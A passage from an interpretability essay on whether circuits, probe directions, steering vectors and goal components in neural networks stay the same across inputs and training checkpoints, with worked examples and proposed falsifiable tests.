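|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 79 | 75 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 97 | 75 | 22 |

With a baseline of 0.65, drawing another sample of the same input type reduces the number of shared connections by 21, and changing the type reduces it by only four more. This gives little sign of a separate circuit for each type, although the search is too noisy to rule out a modest difference. With a baseline of 0.95, another sample of the same type removes only three shared connections, and changing the type removes 22 more, which is good evidence that different connections matter for the two types.

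Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. If two circuits each keep a random share k of the components, their expected Jaccard similarity is about k/(2 − k). This is 0.05 for circuits that keep 10% of the components but 0.54 for circuits that keep 70%, so a similarity of 0.60 would be barely above chance for the larger circuits.

In practice, baseline similarity can be well below 1. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, searched for the connections that vision transformers use to recognise particular classes of object. Circuits found for the same class from different samples of images had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, but were still clearly more similar to one another than to circuits for other classes.

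Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the network. Their method tests connections one at a time, drops any that the circuit can do without, and continues with what is left. If two connections carry the same information, the method can drop either one, after which the other becomes necessary. A slightly different sample could reverse the choice. The network may therefore still use a connection on those inputs even if it is missing from the circuit.

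Because of this redundancy, running each circuit on the other type of input also helps. If the short-sum circuit works as well on long sums as the long-sum circuit does, the two lists may differ only in which of several equivalent connections they include.

### What do certified circuits guarantee?

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) make resampling part of the search. They run an existing search on 1,000 random subsets of the data, made by deleting each example with probability p. A component enters the circuit if more than a share τ of the searches select it. If neither the share selecting it nor the share rejecting it exceeds τ, the method abstains and leaves the component out.

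This gives a guarantee because an example can influence a search only if it survives the deletion. If someone replaces r examples, the chance that at least one replacement survives is 1 − pʳ, so a component's share of the votes can fall by at most that amount. In the main image experiments, the deletion probability p was 0.6 and the vote threshold τ was 0.95. Replacing one image can therefore reduce the share by at most 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55, which is still a majority. Replacing two could reduce it by 0.64, so the guarantee covers only one replacement. The paper states that the certified decision will not change, but its proof shows only that the component keeps a majority, and a share of 0.55 would be below the threshold.

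Switching to a new type of input changes far more than one of the 50 images that define each class. Some of the language experiments guarantee stability against up to 59 changes, but they use p = 0.99 with 100 prompts, so each subset contains one prompt on average. Only connections that the search selects from almost any single prompt are likely to pass.

Certified circuits from 40 runs with different random seeds had a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.973. All the runs used the same images, so this shows that 1,000 subsets are enough to make the vote stable across seeds, but not that a new sample of images would give the same circuit. Abstaining on doubtful components also raises the overlap, because it excludes them whether or not the network uses them.

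Anani and colleagues came closer to testing a change of input type when they repeated the search on other image collections. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with the original ImageNet circuits than ordinary circuits did, especially for images of objects in unusual settings and photographs selected to fool classifiers. To know how much of the remaining difference comes from the new type of image, we would need the overlap between circuits from two separate samples of ImageNet.

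The original circuits reach 94% accuracy on the photographs selected to fool classifiers, compared with 7% for the whole network. This may overstate how well they transfer, because the score uses only images of each circuit's own class. A crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. Running each circuit on images of other classes would show whether it still recognises its own class or is only biased towards it.

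### A direction that depends on the network's state

A component may also have no fixed direction. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, studied a *world model*, a network that predicts how an environment will develop. Their model predicts the motion of two discs that bounce off each other and the walls of a square. At each time step, it computes a new state, a list of 192 numbers, from the previous one. They had previously found a four-dimensional subspace in which a single edit to the state can change a disc's velocity. The model then predicts the next 12 steps as if the disc were moving at the new velocity.

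Chen and Liu followed an edit by running the model with and without it and subtracting one state from the other. After one step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the squared length of this difference was still in the original subspace, depending on the model, compared with about 2% for a random direction. Anyone who monitored only the original four directions could have concluded that the edit had almost disappeared, even though it was still changing the predictions.

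They then calculated where the model's own update carries the subspace. If the columns of U are the four original directions, and J₀, J₁ and so on are the tables of slopes of the update at each state of the unedited run, the directions after k steps are

Uₖ = Jₖ₋₁ ⋯ J₁J₀U.

The subspace spanned by these moving directions contained 86.9% to 97.4% of the squared length after one step and 87.8% to 98.3% after twelve.

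The slopes depend on the state, so the same edit can end up pointing in different directions. Suppose the update rotates an edit by 30° when a disc is in the open and by 90° when it is close to a wall. An edit along (1, 0) becomes (0.87, 0.5) in the open and (0, 1) near the wall. A fixed probe along (1, 0) would detect most of the edit in the open and none of it near the wall.

A component that moves like this is not necessarily still the same component. The map that carries it comes from the network and has no fitted parameters, so it avoids the problem that a sufficiently flexible map can align almost anything. But any sufficiently small edit follows the slopes closely, even one in a random subspace. If that were enough for identity, every component would persist for as long as the model ran, however much its function changed.

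Testing how an edit affects the model's predictions gives better evidence. Chen and Liu replaced the real difference between the two states with the one that the slopes predicted, then let the model continue. They measured how much closer this brought its predictions to the motion it predicts when it observes the new velocity directly. A score of 0 is equivalent to no edit, and 1 means as much improvement as the original edit gave. Median scores across nine models ranged from 0.74 to 1.03. In LSTMs, a different recurrent design, they ranged from 0.89 to 0.99.

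The slopes are less reliable for predicting how a full-sized edit changes the motion itself. When Chen and Liu used only the slopes at the unedited starting state to forecast the change over the next eight steps, the median error was between 19% and 116% of the actual change.

We can reasonably call the moving subspace one component if we define it as a rule that gives a set of directions for each state, and if those directions continue to control velocity. Its effect then stays the same even though its directions change. A stricter test would follow the same edit along two trajectories, convert each resulting difference to the other trajectory's directions, swap them, and check that the discs still change velocity in the same way. To use such a component, we would need to know the state and calculate the slopes at every step, whereas we can find a fixed direction once and reuse it.

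## Which kind of sameness does a stability claim need?

A fixed direction is worth reusing only if it still works for its intended use, which might be detecting dangerous prompts or changing the model's answer. The table lists five claims that depend on finding a component again, and the kind of sameness each one needs.

| Claim | Sameness it needs | Evidence that is not enough | A test that it could fail |
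|---|---|---|---|
| We can reuse an old probe | Direction and threshold, in the same coordinates | An unchanged AUC | Run the old probe unchanged and count false alarms and misses |
| We can reuse an old steering vector | Effect | An accurate probe along the same direction | Add the vector and compare its effect with that of a newly made one |
| We can freeze the weights we located earlier | Place | Fixed weights, if the aim is to protect an ability | Check the indices and training history, then test the ability itself |
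| The model still solves the task in the same way | Role | The same accuracy, or the same heads | Change an intermediate value and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts |
| The agent keeps a goal component distinct from its world model and planner | Selective effect, across checkpoints and inputs | A change in which target the agent pursues | Intervene on each component and measure the effect on all of them |

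### An old probe needs its old threshold

Suppose a probe flags a prompt when its score is above 0. On the old checkpoint, two safe prompts score −3 and −1, and two unsafe ones score 1 and 3. If further training raises every score by 2, the unsafe prompts still rank above the safe ones, so the AUC is still 1. But the probe now flags the safe prompt that used to score −1.

Tsatsos's probes for unsafe prompts showed a similar pattern when moved from base models to their successors. On benchmarks not used to train the probes, the AUC changed by only −0.015 to +0.042 on the *distilled* successors, which had learned from a stronger model's reasoning. But at the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on these successors. Anyone who reuses such a probe as a filter should therefore set the threshold again on the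 new checkpoint.

The threshold also depends on the data. Tsatsos found that, on the same base models, a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in one benchmark caught only 19% to 34% in another.

The coordinates matter because these probes divide each entry of the activations by its standard deviation before weighting it. An old probe has to keep using the base model's standard deviations, or its weights will apply to a different scale. Comparing directions without scaling is also unreliable. In one model family, a few very large entries dominated the unscaled cosine between the old and new directions, so it ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos left out.

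A probe can also transfer because it mostly detects alarming words. Every successor has to represent the words of a prompt, so such a probe should keep working even if the network's representation of harm changes. On the new benchmarks, the probes' AUC was only 0.03 to 0.20 higher than a text-only classifier's. This weakens the inference that the model has kept a feature for harm, though it doesn't matter to someone who just needs a working filter.

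How well a probe works on much later pretraining checkpoints may depend on the type of probe. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict a partly trained model's benchmark performance. One type of probe, trained at step 400,000, still had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. In another model family, the AUC of a different type fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

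### Why is the best probe not the best steering vector?

Researchers often find a direction with a probe and then steer with it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether one direction is best for both purposes. They compared a whole family of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two classes, such as true and false answers. Σ describes how the activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w_λ points along Δμ. As λ gets smaller, it tilts away from entries that vary a lot within a class.

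A two-dimensional example shows why the two purposes can favour different directions. Let the class means differ by Δμ = (4, 2), and let the two entries vary independently and normally within each class, with standard deviations of 4 and 1. The best linear probe divides each entry of Δμ by that entry's variance, which gives weights of (0.25, 2). It has an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for a probe along Δμ, because it gives the noisy first entry little weight.

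The cosine between the best probe direction and Δμ is 0.55. If the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δμ, then a push along the best probe has 55% of the effect of an equally long push along Δμ.

Sadeghi and Becker measured probing and steering in three language models. They adjusted the strength of each steering intervention so that all of them disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. Otherwise, a direction could score higher just by disrupting the model more. Probing worked best with small values of λ and steering with larger ones in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ.

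For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% more strongly than Δμ. But with the same kind of text for probing and steering, this gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. So there is strong evidence that probing and steering work best with different directions, but not that any one direction is always best for steering.

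The distinction also affects how we move a direction into new coordinates. Suppose that checkpoint B represents everything as A does, except that the first entry of each activation vector is ten times as large. A steering push of (1, 1) at A has to become (10, 1) at B to make the same change, while a probe with weights (1, 1) has to become (0.1, 1) to give the same score. A rotation changes both in the same way, but stretching does not, so anyone who claims that a direction is the same "after alignment" should specify whether they mean a direction used for steering or for probing.

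Sadeghi and Becker moved probes and steering vectors between the three models, using the right conversion for each. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUC, and the steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors. The steering percentage was lower than the probe percentage in 11 of 12 cases. Part of this gap comes from the AUC scale, which compresses differences near 1. On a scale without this compression, steering was lower in nine of the 12 cases. The models were unrelated, so two checkpoints of one run might well agree more closely.

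### The same direction with a new effect

A steering vector can keep its direction between checkpoints and still gain or lose its effect. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied *backtracking*, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". Using the same texts, they computed one backtracking vector from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and another from those of a reasoning model fine-tuned from it by distillation. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

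Adding either vector caused backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model. A researcher who compared only the directions would conclude that the component had persisted, while one who compared their effects would conclude that it was new. Ward and colleagues think that fine-tuning connected an existing representation to a new behaviour. The base model's vector was also a poor probe for backtracking, because the direction was active in many contexts.

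A vector can also keep part of its effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took steering vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning in chat and mathematics models, and added them to the base models of the same families. The base models gained 28% to 74% as much as they did from vectors trained on them directly. A partial gain is hard to interpret, because the direction might have rotated or the later layers might respond to it less. Fitting a rotation on ordinary text and repeating the test would help distinguish these explanations.

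### What does freezing a component protect?

Freezing the units that we located earlier keeps their weights fixed, but doesn't guarantee that they will keep doing the same thing. A frozen unit that computes σ(h₁ − h₂) outputs 1 when its inputs are 3 and 2. If training changes an earlier layer so that the inputs become 3 and 5, the unit outputs 0.

Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, measured how much this matters. Aguilar took an image classifier that had learned 100 classes of photographs, froze 70% of its units, and trained it to read digits. The frozen units were chosen by the size of their contribution to the next layer. When the connections from trainable units into frozen ones were cut, the network kept 57% accuracy on the test photographs. When those connections stayed in place, choosing units this way did worse than choosing them at random.

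In a transformer, nearly everything reads from the shared residual stream, so Aguilar's experiments left these paths open. The language model Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 150 invented facts under different freezing rules, and it learned about 99% of them in every case. The table shows its lowest accuracy on three older multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 0.25.

| What stayed frozen | Accuracy on old tasks |
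|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.263 |
| Attention | 0.356 |
| Attention and a random 35% of MLP weights | 0.426 |
| Attention and the 35% of MLP weights whose changes should disturb the output most | 0.502 |
| Model before the new training | 0.577 |

Choosing the weights carefully helped, but the model still lost some of its old ability. The successful rule estimates how much damage changing a weight would do, whereas a circuit search estimates how much a component contributes now.

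### When does a model still solve a task in the same way?

A claim that a network's method is stable requires evidence that the roles its components play stay the same. Stable accuracy or a stable list of heads isn't enough. In Pythia-160M, the heads that copied names changed while the steps of the name task stayed much the same. Conversely, a feature can remain available while the network changes how it uses it.

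*Represented but misread* gives an example with negated statements. Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every base and fine-tuned model. Yet several base models answered questions about these statements poorly, and fine-tuning corrected their answers. A researcher who tracked only the probe would have seen no change, even though the models had become better at using the feature to answer.

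Whether a role persists also depends on how finely we describe it. Suppose a network adds numbers digit by digit at checkpoint A and looks up memorised answers at checkpoint B. It "adds two numbers" at both checkpoints, but it computes a carry only at A. A stability claim therefore has to name the intermediate step that should be present at both checkpoints, such as computing the carry.

### Can we separate a goal from a map?

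The hardest claim in the table is about an *agent*, a network that chooses actions in an environment. Suppose an agent walks through mazes towards one of several objects. Its goal component would determine which object it heads for. Its world model would record which squares are blocked and what each move does. Its planner would use both to find a route.

To find a goal component again, we need to show that changing it still changes the agent's target. To show that it remains a distinct component, we also need to show that changing it leaves the agent's map and ability to plan intact. In a hypothetical test, we patch the goal subspace with activations from another maze where the agent has a different target. We then measure map knowledge by using a probe at a later layer to decode which squares are blocked.

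| Invented result of changing the goal subspace | Target choice changes | Map knowledge changes |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 90% of trials | 5% of trials |
| Checkpoint B | 85% of trials | 40% of trials |

The intervention's effect on target choice has hardly changed, so we have found the component again. However, its boundary has not persisted, because at checkpoint B the same intervention also disturbs the map in 40% of trials, a rise of 35 points. With 200 trials at each checkpoint, the standard error of that rise is about 4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

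The network may have begun to store goals and maps in overlapping directions. But the map at B might be easier to disturb, in which case changing a random subspace of the same size would have a similar effect. Or the search at B might have included a map direction by mistake. Repeating the search on new mazes with a new random seed would show how often that happens.

The activations we patch in must come from a maze with different walls. If both mazes had the same walls, the patch would leave map knowledge unchanged even if the subspace encoded the entire map.

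Testing the planner requires another measure, because the route *should* change when the target does. The planner is intact if the agent's route to the new target is about as short as it would normally be. We also need to change the map and check that the target stays the same. This second test works only in mazes where the change gives the agent no reason to prefer another target. Making the original target much farther away, for example, would give it a reason.

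### What have researchers found inside agents?

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Its choice depended partly on distance. Predicting its choice from three distances was correct in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese.

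About halfway through the network, the team found 11 of 128 channels that tracked the cheese's position. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the network's most likely move at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single activation to a high value could also send the network to a chosen part of the maze.

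The 11% suggests that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position. They are also only part of the mechanism, since moving the cheese itself redirected the network more reliably than editing all 11 channels.

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but a record of where the cheese is could equally belong to the map. They also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations without cheese from those with it. Subtracting this vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. The vector worked in another maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The network may therefore have failed to detect the cheese, rather than detecting it and pursuing something else. The evidence that an edit changed the goal would be more convincing if a later probe could still locate the cheese while the network went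 to the corner.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied plans in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The network keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of its three layers. Their probes could predict from these numbers whether the agent would later step onto a square or push a box off it, and in which direction.

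The team then added the probes' weight vectors to the activations to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. The table gives the range of success rates over the three layers.

| Change to the plan | Vectors from trained probes | Random vectors of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes a longer path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Agent pushes a box along a longer route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

In this agent, the same vectors worked both as probes and for steering. Sadeghi and Becker's results do not rule this out. The random vectors also succeeded fairly often in some layers, so a 30% success rate would have meant very little without the comparison to them.

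Bush and colleagues also examined 50 checkpoints from the first fifth of training. The plan became easier to decode over the same period in which the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time before its first move. This links the plan representation to planning behaviour. The team trained new probes at every checkpoint because the correct labels depend on what the agent goes on to do. The results show that plans could be decoded throughout this period, but not that the agent kept representing them along the same directions. The team tested the plan's effect by intervening on the fully trained agent.

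The same method could test persistence with two more steps. We could score an early checkpoint's probe, without retraining it, against the later agent's own behaviour, then add that probe's vectors to the later agent's activations. If the old vectors failed to change the agent's behaviour but vectors from a new probe succeeded, the plan would still affect behaviour but would be represented in different coordinates.

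Some evidence suggests that such plans generalize to new inputs. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan representation that predicted actions about 50 steps ahead. They also extended the trained network to puzzles much larger than those it was trained on.

It is less clear that a planner and a world model are separate parts. In the later paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that a Sokoban network stores future moves in certain channels. The weights between these channels encode how each action changes position, which is part of a world model. The same weights extend the plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, so deleting them should damage both planning and the model of movement. The claim that this network's planner stays distinct from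 its world model may therefore fail even at a single checkpoint.

These studies show that researchers can find and manipulate goal-related and plan-related activity in small agents. They don't test whether a separate goal component persists, because none of them intervenes on one goal component at several checkpoints while measuring its effects on the map and the planner.

### A test that a stability claim could fail

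Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. For a claim about stability, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. State the claim, including the checkpoints, the kind of sameness and the inputs it covers.
2. List the permitted transformations, such as one rotation of the residual stream, and fit them on ordinary activations.
3. Write down which results would count as success, failure or no decision.
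4. Match the components on one dataset.
5. Intervene on a different dataset, without changing the match.
6. Repeat the intervention with shuffled matches, random directions and components found again on the unchanged network.

*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) considers only transformations that reorder coordinates or change their signs. One of its experiments transferred steering vectors between two fine-tuned copies of a model. For the MLP blocks, the paper reports only the layer where a vector made on the target copy had its most consistently detectable effect. Such a reference is important because if even a vector made on the target copy has no effect, the failure of a transferred one is little evidence about whether the component persisted.

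The random directions matter because almost any disturbance can have some effect. Ward and colleagues found that adding random noise also made their reasoning model write "Wait" more often, though the backtracking vector had a larger effect.

Setting the criteria in advance can produce an unsatisfying result. Sadeghi and Becker decided before their experiments what would count as strong or weak transfer between models, and nine of their 12 cases were inconclusive. They could still report that probes tended to transfer better, but they couldn't move the thresholds afterwards to get a cleaner result.

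For the invented maze agent, we could require the goal subspace to change the target in at least 80% of trials at both checkpoints. We could also require it to disturb the map in at most 5 percentage points more trials than a random subspace. If the random subspace disturbs the map in 3% of trials at both checkpoints, the limit is 8%. A then passes with 5%, while B fails with 40% even though it meets the 80% requirement for changing the target.

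If repeated searches at A gave map effects of between 3% and 7%, re-estimation would not explain the failure at B. If they gave anything from 5% to 45%, we couldn't tell whether the boundary had changed or the search had found a different one. In that case, we would need a more reliable way to find the goal subspace before comparing the checkpoints again.
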